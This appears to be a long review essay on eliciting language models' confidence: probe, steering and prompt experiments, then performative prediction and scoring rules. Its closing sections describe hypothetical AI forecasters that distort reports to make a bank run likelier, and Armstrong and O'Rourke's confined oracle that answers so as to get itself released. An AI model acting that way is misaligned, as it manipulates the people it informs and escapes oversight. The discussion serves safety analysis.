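Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found a model's credences. An earlier team trained probes that classified sentences about common facts as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned a property that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence can't rule out every such property either, because "most Westerners believe this" also behaves fairly coherently. There is also weak evidence against uniformity, since the pattern that separates true from false seems to differ between plain and negated statements about cities.

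Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs should also be stable over time. This matters for interference, because saying that a question changed a credence requires comparing the credence at two moments. Some changes are reasonable, since a model can pick up new information during a conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein think that both the philosophy and the measurement techniques are too undeveloped to set a standard for stability. Experiments at Google DeepMind have since made progress on the narrower problem of whether a model has a usable state at all before the question.

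### Looking for a stored state

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested the two pictures directly. They showed Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier. A line break followed, then instructions to rate its confidence using one of ten classes, and then a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow, so any information about confidence there must have formed before the request.

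In one experiment, the researchers used activation steering: they took the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence cases and added it while the model was running. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating and worked best in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. One would expect this order if the state forms just after the answer and the model passes it on to the colon when it has to write a rating.

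Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the activations at the line break already hold the model's confidence, or only the answer from which it works out its confidence later. They copied these activations from one question to another. When activations from a low-confidence case replaced those in a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than the disruption from swaps between cases of similar confidence.

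They also replaced the activations at the answer with averaged ones, which pushed the rating down to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations only at the line break brought back part of the confidence. In another test, they blocked the paths that carry information between tokens, and concluded that at the final colon the model does not compute confidence afresh from the question and answer.

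These results support the idea of a stored state and begin to supply the mechanism that Keeling and Street found missing. But the recovery was only partial, and Kumaran and colleagues accept that storage may be one of several overlapping routes to the rating. In their main experiments, they also told the model not to reason before rating itself. They report supporting evidence from a reasoning model, Magistral Small 24B, but a state that forms after a short trivia answer may not persist through pages of reconsideration.

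The stored state also explained much of the variation in the ratings that the answer's token probabilities left unexplained. So the ratings reflect more than the answer's probability, though it is unclear what else.

### Does the state guide behaviour?

A credence should guide action, and Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires something similar. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, from March 2026, tested this by having four models answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then giving them the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy was 63.7% in the first round and 69.1% on the questions it still chose to answer in the second.

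GPT-4o's first-round answer probability, corrected for calibration, predicted its abstentions much better than question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 77%. In all four models, stated credences helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for answer probability, even though the stated credences were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

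The researchers then steered Gemma 3's activations. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. They estimated that about 67% of the effect came from moving probability between the abstain option and the real answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

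This shows less about credence than the size of the effect suggests. The researchers found the steering direction by comparing questions where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining with questions where the two were close in probability. Adding that direction should change the abstention rate whether or not it represents confidence that an answer is true.

In the same study, after Gemma 3 had read the options but before it answered, a probe of its activations accounted for 39% of the variation in the credences it later stated. In the trivia experiments, where the model had no options to read, steering just before the answer did not change the rating. A usable state may therefore form at different points in different tasks, or information about the later credence may be present early without the model using it for its rating.

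### Credence or readiness to commit?

Even if a state exists and affects behaviour, it could be about something other than whether the answer is true. Kumaran (2026) examined this in June in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In the first stage, a model answers a question and then, in a separate exchange, rates how likely the answer is to be correct. In the second stage, it sees the question and its answer again and must either commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain. The first-stage prompts do not mention this choice.

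For each confidence measure, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for predicting the decision and another for predicting whether the answer was correct. The gap is the first minus the second, so it is positive if the measure predicts the decision better than correctness. Four models without extended reasoning each took two tests, one of factual questions and one of harder science and engineering questions, making eight combinations of model and test.

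| Confidence measure | Range of gaps | Median gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated, on a labelled ten-step scale | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated, as a number from 0 to 100 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Answer probability | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for the numerical scale excludes one combination in which the model wrote "100" in more than 98% of cases. The gap for answer probabilities was not reliably above zero. The pattern stayed the same when Kumaran removed a cautionary passage from the decision prompt.

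A rating that concerns only truth can still predict decisions better than it predicts correctness. For example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster might honestly report a credence of 0.9 for half her answers and 0.6 for the other half, and abstain whenever her credence is below 0.75. Her credence then predicts her decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But 10% of her 0.9 answers are wrong and 60% of her 0.6 answers are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, a gap of 0.30.

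Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to avoid it by removing what the two measures share. For each combination, he fits a straight line that predicts the stated credence from the answer probability, and keeps the part that the line doesn't predict. He argues that if the stated credence were only a noisy version of the same evidence, this remainder should predict nothing. For the labelled scale, the remainder predicted the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but for correctness the median was 0.49, about what random scores would give. In the reverse analysis, which removes the stated credence from the answer probability, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

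Kumaran concludes that a stated credence is best understood as a readout of the model's readiness to commit to its answer. The data fit this well, but they also fit a less surprising explanation. The model may estimate how likely its answer is to be correct, make errors, and use the same faulty estimate for both the rating and the decision. The errors would then help to predict the decision but not the truth. So the remainder should predict nothing only if the errors affect the rating but not the decision. Someone who overrates her knowledge of rivers will state high credences and make bad bets, but these are still her credences. Kumaran himself says that a poorly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence, and that stated credences carry some information about correctness.

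Results were similar for four reasoning models on four tests. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. Each model saw its earlier reasoning both when it rated its answer and when it decided whether to commit. A doubt in that text could lower the rating and also lead to abstention, even if the model had no stored credence. The gap therefore doesn't show which of the two pictures is correct for these models, where the second is most plausible.

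Kumaran also examined activations in Gemma 4 31B, a newer model in the same family, running without extended reasoning. He trained two probes on the activations just after the model's answer, one to predict its later decision to answer or abstain and the other to predict whether the answer was correct. The first reached an AUROC of 0.94 and the second only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations. Along the decision direction, the cases formed two clusters. The smaller contained 15.7% of cases, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained.

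These activations came from a run without the prompt that asks the model to commit or abstain, so they contained information about the decision before the model had to make it. This supports the first picture, but Kumaran got the activations by showing the model the question again, together with the words "Your previous answer" and the answer. Presenting an answer this way may invite the model to review it, so the state he found may differ slightly from the one the model was in when it first answered. The weak result for correctness is also ambiguous, since a probe can't recover knowledge that the model lacks. All the confidence measures combined predicted correctness about as well as the probe did, at roughly 0.66.

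In the steering test, Kumaran took the direction that separates high from low stated credence and removed the part it shared with the corresponding direction for answer probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining credence direction made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already abstained so rarely. Steering along the part specific to answer probability also changed the decision, so both kinds of information can affect whether the model abstains. Kumaran derived the credence direction from activations just after the answer but added it at the end of the later prompt, where the model decides whether to abstain. The test therefore shows that the decision responds to this direction, but not that the model normally gets the information from the state it formed after answering.

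That state could be a credence that the answer is true, or it could be a tendency to stand by the answer. Such a tendency might depend on how fluent the answer seems or how cautious training has made the model. Kumaran suggests that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning may favour signals that regulate caution and abstention without tying them closely to correctness. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, a state that training selected only to regulate caution and abstention would not be a belief in the answer, even if it predicted the model's behaviour perfectly.

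An experimenter can separate a credence from a readiness to commit by changing how serious a mistake would be while keeping the evidence the same. The credence should stay the same, while the readiness to commit should fall as mistakes become more serious. Kumaran removed the cautionary passage from the decision prompt, and GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions fell from 72% to 35%. But only the decision prompt changed, and the model had already stated its credence by then. To test whether the stored state changes, an experimenter would have to mention how serious a mistake would be before the model answers.

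## Does asking a language model for its confidence change that confidence?

An experimenter can test the effect of a confidence request the way Rutström and Wilcox tested the effect of belief questions on their students. A model answers a set of questions with a request for its confidence in the prompt, then answers them again without the request. The experimenter compares the two conditions using a measure that exists in both, such as the answer probability, the share of correct answers, or what the model does later in the conversation. Stated credences can't be compared, because the model doesn't state one when nobody asks.

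A difference still needs interpreting, because the request may have changed the model's credence or only the way the model reports it.

### Questioning identical copies

Rutström and Wilcox had to compare different students because they couldn't observe the same student both with and without having heard the question. With a model, a researcher can start two conversations from the same parameters, ask for confidence in only one, and compare what the model does in each. Nothing passes between the conversations unless the developer has added a memory feature. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) relied on this to get confidence estimates from Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview without giving the models a memory of their first answers, which they point out is impossible with people.

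A researcher who asks for confidence in a fresh conversation still has to decide what context to include. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the later prompt shows the model the question, the four options and an answer labelled "Your previous answer", and asks it for a confidence class without any reasoning. Apart from that label, the model has no record in this conversation of having chosen the answer.

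That statement may affect the result. In the 2025 experiments, the models showed a strong choice-supportive bias. They were more confident in an answer because it was their own, and so were less likely to change it. Leaving the answer out avoids this bias, but the new copy may reach a different answer, and its confidence would then be about a different claim.

It is also unclear whose credence the researcher has measured. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the beliefs of an underlying model from those of an instance, which is the model together with a particular text in its context window. It finds that beliefs change meaningfully while a model deliberates, so attributing them to the instance is sometimes useful. Two instances with different prompts may then have different credences. Comparing them can show that a request changes the credence, but not what the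 model's credence is apart from any prompt.

### Removing the request

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the most direct test so far. They used the same 30 open models in which they had found a weak correlation between written confidence scores and answer probabilities. In their main experiment, the prompt asked for an answer followed by a confidence score from 0 to 10, so the model read the request before answering. They then repeated all eight classification tasks without asking for a score.

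The pretrained models got two versions of the prompt that included the request. One put the request in an opening instruction, and the other repeated it after every question. The accuracy figures below are adjusted so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1.

| Models and prompt | Adjusted accuracy | Average answer probability | ECE of answer probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
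| Pretrained, request in opening instruction | 0.405 | 0.569 | 0.140 |
| Pretrained, request after every question | 0.413 | 0.596 | 0.129 |
| Pretrained, no request | 0.405 | 0.617 | 0.122 |
| Instruction-tuned, with request | 0.367 | 0.875 | 0.286 |
| Instruction-tuned, no request | 0.370 | 0.881 | 0.294 |

The request made no significant difference to accuracy in either the pretrained or the instruction-tuned models. In the pretrained models, it lowered the average answer probability by 0.048 or 0.021, depending on the prompt, and both drops were statistically significant. In the instruction-tuned models, the drop was only 0.006, and none of the measures changed significantly. A rough calculation from the published test statistic gives a 95% interval for that change from a rise of about 0.01 to a drop of about 0.02, so a large shift in the average is unlikely.

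The drop in the pretrained models may have little to do with confidence. The two prompts that included a request differed by 0.027, more than the 0.021 difference between the prompt that asked after every question and the one with no request. Removing the request also removed other text, including the confidence scores in two worked examples. Those scores, 5 and 6 out of 10 in one prompt and 4 and 5 in the other, may have suggested doubt, although the prompt with the lower scores had the smaller drop. If Hofweber and colleagues are right about pretrained models, the numbers that changed were forecasts of text rather than credences.

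For instruction-tuned models, this is the best evidence that asking has little effect. But a comparison of averages would miss the effect if asking raised the answer probability on half the questions and lowered it equally on the other half. Many answer probabilities were also already close to 1, so they had little room to rise.

A bigger limitation is the choice of measure. The answer probability correlates only weakly with the written number, so its stability is weak evidence about whatever determines that number. If the written number mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit, as Kumaran's experiments suggest, asking for confidence could change this readiness without affecting the answer probability.

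Zhang and colleagues also did not test the most ordinary case, in which a user reads the answer and then asks "How sure are you?" They leave it for future work because it needs a separate set-up, and they suggest it may show whether reflecting on a finished answer changes the confidence the model expresses. Asking then can't change the probability the answer had when the model wrote it, but it could lead the model to reassess the answer.

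Most of the models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and even the newest, from the 2025 Qwen3 family, are far behind the strongest models of autumn 2026. The models were also instructed to answer without explanation, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

### Does the request change later answers?

Asking a model for its confidence could affect its later answers even if it doesn't change the first one, because the number the model writes can become part of its later input. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested whether stating its confidence makes a model more resistant to persuasion. Six models answered 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then received up to four rounds of messages arguing for the wrong answer.

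After each round, the researchers asked the original question again in a separate prompt and checked whether "Yes" or "No" was more probable. They kept this check out of the conversation so it couldn't influence later rounds. They then repeated the experiment, asking for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. Research on people had suggested that this would strengthen resistance.

Instead, average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. That count is weak evidence by itself, since 18 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The results for individual models are more informative:

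- Qwen 2.5-72B became less resistant in all 21 combinations of dataset and persuasion strategy, by 6 to 25 percentage points.
- GPT-4o-mini lost 18.7 points on average. But when the messages used only the basic appeals, it lost 25.8 points on hate speech and barely changed on facts or medicine.
- Mistral 7B became more resistant on medical questions. With the basic appeals, its score rose from 4.7% to 28.1%.

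The way Huang and colleagues calculate resistance could explain some of the increases. The score is 100 minus the percentage of all questions on which the model switched from the right answer to the wrong one. A question the model gets wrong from the start therefore counts as resistance. If asking for confidence made a model's first answers less accurate, its score could go up even if the model were no harder to persuade.

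When models changed their answers, their confidence scores started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell from round to round before the change. Huang and colleagues suggest that the extra task of stating a number may bring out hidden uncertainty or interfere with whatever keeps the answer stable. They also suggest that the number may be a surface signal, only weakly linked to any stable internal state. Another possibility is that the falling scores earlier in the conversation make the model more likely to abandon its answer.

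Asking for confidence changed the yes-or-no answers here as well as the reported confidence, but this doesn't establish that the model's credence changed. A model may give in to an insistent user while its internal state still favours the original answer, and asking for confidence may affect how easily it gives in. Testing whether the request alone shifts the answer would require a condition in which the model states its confidence several times and nobody argues with it.

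All six models are old by autumn 2026 standards, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no frontier-scale models. The six models also moved in different directions, which gives little reason to expect the same effect in all models.

### Changing how one asks

Other studies always ask for confidence but vary the wording of the request or the text around it. Zhang and colleagues gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a short remark before the task. Without a remark, the average stated confidence was 8.43 out of 10. Praise raised it to 8.81, criticism to 8.61, and irrelevant remarks, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, to 8.65.

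The correlation between stated confidence and answer probability was 0.27 without a remark and between 0.13 and 0.18 with one. Telling the models to match their stated confidence to their internal probabilities had no significant effect on the average confidence or the correlation.

The lower correlation isn't enough to tell whether the remark about a toaster changed the model's credence or only its report. The remark came before the answer, so it could have affected both numbers. The obvious interpretation is still that only the report changed, because a remark about a toaster is no reason to be surer of an answer.

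Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence question in several prompts, one of which asked for the probability that the answer was *wrong*. They subtracted that probability from 1. If the model's credences are coherent, the result should match the probability it gives when asked how likely the answer is to be right.

This reversed question moved DeepSeek Flash's stated confidence only about half as far as a plain paraphrase did, but it moved Claude Sonnet 5's slightly further, by an average of 0.066 compared with 0.053. Asking about error therefore did not consistently change the answers more than paraphrasing did. DeepSeek ran at temperature 0, so random sampling should explain little of its movement. Some of Sonnet's movement may be chance, since it ran at the provider's default setting.

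Their data also give some evidence about the effect of timing, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. When DeepSeek rated its finished answers in response to a second prompt, its average rating was 0.776. When it gave its confidence along with the answer, the average must have been at least 0.88, because its accuracy was 0.909, its ECE was 0.029, and average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. DeepSeek's ratings were therefore much lower when it gave them afterwards, and they were less well calibrated.

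For Sonnet, asking afterwards raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.048 to 0.075, a smaller change than for DeepSeek. But the two methods differ in wording as well as timing, so the drop in DeepSeek's ratings may not be due to reflection. We also can't tell from the written numbers alone whether the credence changed. Both models were recent in September 2026, so this small study is the most up to date of the experiments on wording.

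In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tried ten wordings of the prompt on 11 models and found that stated credences hardly moved when the answer's meaning stayed the same. The standard deviation across wordings averaged about 0.01 on one set of science questions and 0.02 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. They varied the instruction to answer, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", so their result is compatible with that of Meyer and colleagues, who varied the question about confidence.

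This stability is less impressive because stated credences were barely sensitive to the answer's meaning. Xia and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and computed a sensitivity score, which compares the gap in confidence between answers with different meanings to the gap between answers with the same meaning. A method that ignores the answer scores 0. Stated credences scored 0.03 on the science questions and 0.07 on PopQA, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True).

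A model might name the Loire in one sample and the Rhône in another, and state nearly the same confidence each time. Stated confidence that hardly depends on the answer can stay the same across prompts even if the model's credence in that answer changes. The models included Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, so these results are also about older systems.

Newer models may be more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* considers whether a model has coherent beliefs at all if it puts an event at 60% but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. It reports that such inconsistencies are much less common in the most capable models. In weaker models, the different responses can sometimes be explained by a single underlying variable that the model converts into numbers in different ways. If so, changing the question would change the model's report without changing its credence.

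### Whose answer is it?

The largest changes in confidence occur when a researcher changes who appears to have given the answer. In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open instruction-tuned models a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in, either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. They did this for each of the four options, so the answer attributed to the model was often one it would not have chosen.

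The study asked for confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". In the table, the rise is the average confidence in answers presented as the model's own minus the average confidence in the same answers presented as the user's. The last three columns give the average ECE across the open models.

| Method | Rise, six open models | Rise, GPT-5.2 | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned, own answer | ECE, tuned, user's answer |
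| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.181 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Seven phrases | 0.268 | 0.222 | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The size of the effect varied widely between models. For percentages, the rise was 0.015 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.354 in Qwen3 30B. Confidence also rose on average on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions, and exam questions without answer options. Some wrong answers got a confidence near 0 when they came from the user and up to 60% when they appeared to be the model's own.

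The confidence numbers were incoherent in both conditions. Only one of the four options can be correct, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was about 135% to 243% for the user's answers and 198% to 315% for the model's.

The pretrained models appear only in the calibration comparison because they don't have a chat format with separate turns for user and model. They had a lower expected calibration error than the tuned models did when the tuned models judged answers presented as their own. Presenting the answers as the user's closed part of this gap for P(True) and most of it for percentages, and with the seven phrases it made the tuned models better calibrated than the pretrained ones. These results are useful for anyone who wants a better-calibrated number, but they don't show whether asking for confidence interferes more with a tuned model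 than with a pretrained one.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues explain the rise as a form of self-consistency, in which the model gives higher confidence to an answer because the answer appears to be its own. A higher credence could be reasonable, since a competent model's choice of an answer is some evidence that the answer is correct, much as the offer of a bet on a football match can be informative. The evidence is misleading here only because the researchers filled in the answers themselves. The rise in P(True) fits this explanation because it shows that the effect isn't limited to how the model picks its digits.

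But instruction tuning may also have taught the models to stand by whatever appears in their own turn, whether or not they are sure it is true. That would raise P(True) too, because this measure still depends on how the model replies to a question about the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model's credence changed or only its report. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording. When asking for percentages, for instance, one referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer", so the position of the answer may not explain the whole effect.

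Better calibration and less interference are different goals. Moving the model's answer into the user's message may give a researcher a more accurate estimate of whether the answer is correct, but the model's credence when it gave the answer in its own turn may have been the inflated one. GPT-5.2 is newer than the models in most of these experiments, though OpenAI has since released stronger ones. The effect was smaller in GPT-5.2 than the average for the open models, but it appeared with all three methods.

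### Answering the same question repeatedly

A model's probabilities can also change without anyone asking about confidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, adding each new answer to a sequence. Because the possible answers were fixed, the researchers could compute a model's exact probability distribution over those answers at every step.

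Researchers have tested whether a model's probabilities form what mathematicians call a martingale, which means that the average of the possible next probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equals the present probability. Suppose a model gives "the Loire" a probability of 0.7, and this would rise to 0.8 after it writes "the Loire" once. If it writes another river instead, the probability of "the Loire" should fall to about 0.47, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.47 is about 0.7. If the probability stayed at 0.7 instead of falling, the average would be 0.77, so the model would on average become more confident in "the Loire" just by answering, without learning anything about France.

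Kim and colleagues found this kind of drift in the early steps, but after enough repetitions the probabilities settled into a coherent distribution. Putting some answers in the prompt at the start made them settle faster, and fine-tuning the model reduced the early drift. Neither method made the model less accurate.

This is stronger evidence that the model's state changed than a new written number would be, because the researchers read the probabilities directly from the output distribution. But those probabilities may partly reflect the model's forecast of how a list of repeated answers will continue, rather than its credence about the question. Also, repeated answering caused the change, not a request for confidence.

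The result still matters for anyone who estimates confidence by counting how often a model's answers agree, because each answer can affect the next if they all come from one conversation. Sampling each answer in a separate conversation avoids this. A researcher who waited for the probabilities to settle would get a more coherent distribution, but not necessarily the one the model had before its first answer.

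## What does a stated probability mean when stating it changes the event?

Most of the questions in the experiments so far had answers that no reply could change. Forecasts about people can change the outcome, because people may hear them and react. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) gives the example of an inflation forecast, which affects what consumers do and therefore affects inflation.

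A performative prediction influences the event it is about. The term comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies machine-learning models whose use changes the data they are supposed to predict. Publishing a forecast can be enough to influence the event, much as betting on falling asleep can keep the bettor awake.

### How a proper scoring rule can reward a wrong forecast

Take the newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Suppose readers react in such a way that a report *r* makes the probability of a run

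*p* = 0.3 + 0.5*r*

If a report of *r* makes the event's probability 0.3 + 0.5*r*, then a report of 0.9 leads to a probability of 0.75 and a report of 0.5 leads to 0.55, so both are wrong once readers have seen them. A fixed point is a report that equals the event's probability after the forecaster makes it. The only fixed point here is 0.6, so 0.6 is the only accurate forecast.

Now suppose the AI knows how readers react and wants the lowest Brier penalty it can get. Its expected penalty is

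*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − 2*r*) + *r*² = (0.3 + 0.5*r*)(1 − 2*r*) + *r*² = 0.3 − 0.1*r*

The penalty falls steadily as the report rises, so the AI minimizes it by reporting 1, even though the probability of a run is then only 0.8.

As before, the penalty is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how unpredictable the event is, and (*r* − *p*)², which reflects how inaccurate the report is.

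| Report | Probability of a run | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Unlike a forecaster asked about a river, the AI can lower its penalty by making the event more predictable. Raising its stated probability from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.04 to the penalty for inaccuracy but removes 0.08 from the penalty for unpredictability. The higher statement also makes a run more likely, although nobody asked the AI to do that.

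The report also loses most of its information. Suppose the accurate forecast were some other number and readers still moved halfway towards whatever the AI reported. The AI would do best to report 1 whenever the accurate forecast was above 0.5, and 0 whenever it was below. A reader who saw a report of 1 couldn't tell a bank with an accurate forecast of 0.51 from one with an accurate forecast of 0.99.

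Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier penalty, there are cases with a single accurate report in which some other report scores better. They also show that if one draws the influence at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never accurate, unless it is at the edge of the scale. A small exaggeration shows why. Moving the report from 0.6 to 0.61 adds 0.000025 to the penalty for inaccuracy but cuts the penalty for unpredictability by about 0.001. The exception is an accurate forecast of exactly 0.5, where a small shift in the probability hardly changes how predictable the event is.

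### When no report is accurate, or several are

Sometimes no reported probability can be accurate. Suppose an event is certain to happen if the reported probability is below 0.5 and certain not to happen otherwise. Every report is then wrong, because none matches the probability it produces. Reporting 0.5 gives the lowest Brier penalty, although the event then has probability 0, and 0.5 is no closer to 0 than to 1.

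*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, gives a simplified example. If a forecast puts the probability of many Covid-19 cases above one half, policymakers introduce social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise, they do nothing and there are many cases.

More than one report can also be accurate. Suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.1 after a report below one half and 0.9 after any other report. Reports of 0.1 and 0.9 are then both accurate, and both have an expected Brier penalty of 0.09. Accuracy can't determine which one to give, although the choice matters a great deal to the bank. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.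 It also raises a related worry about whether such predictors are valuable.

If the influence is continuous, meaning that a small change in the report never makes the probability jump, at least one report is accurate. The resulting probability minus the report can't be negative when the report is 0, because no probability is below 0, and can't be positive when the report is 1, because no probability is above 1. Since this difference changes without jumping, it must equal zero for some report, and that report is accurate. Brouwer's fixed point theorem gives the same result for any finite number of outcomes. The argument fails in the Covid-19 example because the probability jumps at one half. If policymakers reacted gradually, so that a report *r* led to a probability of 1 − *r*, a report of 0.5 would be accurate.

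Continuity allows more than one such report. There is only one if changing the report always changes the probability by a smaller amount, in a fixed proportion, as when readers move half as far as the forecast. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank example, the probability of a run is a smooth function of the report, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecaster who minimises the Brier penalty would then report 1 and make a run about 95% likely, although a report of 0.1 would have been accurate and would probably have left the bank standing.

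### How large the errors can be

The size of the error depends on how strongly the report influences the event. Let *s* be the slope, the amount by which the probability changes per unit of change in the report. For the Brier penalty, setting the derivative to zero shows that a best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

*r* − *p* = *s*(*r* − 0.5)

So the error is at most half the slope. If readers reacted half as strongly, with *p* = 0.45 + 0.25*r*, the accurate forecast would still be 0.6, but the AI would do best by reporting 0.65. The probability of a run would then be 0.6125, so the report would be off by less than 0.04.

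Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this bound for differentiable scoring rules and any number of outcomes. They also prove a bound on how far the best report can be from the fixed point if the slope is always below 1. Without that condition, no useful bound of this kind holds.

The bound depends on the scoring rule. With two outcomes and a known limit on the slope, one can choose a rule under which the best report is as close to accurate as one likes. But the stakes then differ enormously across the probability scale. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a human expert would get millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that the difference in stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. An AI trained with such a rule might forecast well in one part of the scale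 and badly in another.

When there are three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence the forecast might have within a given limit. When that influence is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee shrinks no faster than in proportion to it. So a better scoring rule can, in theory, correct a forecast of whether the bank will fail, but it can't in general correct a forecast of which of three banks will fail first.

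Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 randomly generated linear influences, using the quadratic rule. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, and half of the distances were above 0.076. A report that is 0.07 too high on one outcome and 0.07 too low on another is at a distance of about 0.1. Substantial errors therefore don't require a carefully chosen counterexample. But because the influences were random, we can't infer from these figures how large the errors would be for real banks or elections.

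### Retraining until the forecast settles

All of this assumes that the forecaster accounts for its own influence when it chooses a report. One could instead train it to match the outcomes that followed its last report, as if those outcomes would have happened whatever it had reported.

Suppose the newspaper's AI starts by reporting 1. This makes the probability of a run 0.8, so after retraining the AI reports 0.8. That makes the probability 0.7, and further rounds give 0.65, 0.625 and so on towards 0.6. A report is performatively stable if no other report would score better when the probability it leads to is held fixed. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a report is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. The report of 1 isn't stable because it leads to a probability of 0.8, and a report of 0.8 would score better against that probability.

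*Performative Prediction* distinguishes stability from performative optimality. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected penalty after accounting for its own influence on the event. Neither property implies the other. In the bank example, a forecast of 0.6 is stable and a forecast of 1 is optimal.

*Performative Prediction* proves that repeated retraining settles if the penalty is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't react too strongly, and shows that it can fail to settle if any of these conditions doesn't hold. In the Covid-19 example, the reports would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If there are several fixed points, the starting point can determine which one the AI reaches. With Oesterheld and colleagues' curve, an AI that starts slightly above 0.6 ends up at 0.9, and one that starts slightly below ends up at 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues see an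 advantage in this, because the AI doesn't choose between fixed points in pursuit of a goal, but which one it reaches still matters to the bank's customers.

Training on past data holds the outcomes fixed, but Hudson lists several ways an AI could still come to exploit its influence on events. A model might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might select the models that score best, including those that do so by influencing events. Or a model might learn from historical data to aim for a good score, and later be used where its answers affect the outcome. Hudson doesn't offer evidence that current models exploit their influence in these ways.

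### AI systems that only answer questions

In AI safety, this concern grew out of proposals for an "oracle", a system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pointed out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers. They assumed the worst case, in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent, receives its highest reward if it is released, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. Such a system would give that answer whatever it was asked.

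Their main remedy is the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, a random mechanism occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule. When the answer isn't hidden, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. The oracle therefore has no reason to influence its readers, and its best answer is the value it expects if nobody reads the answer.

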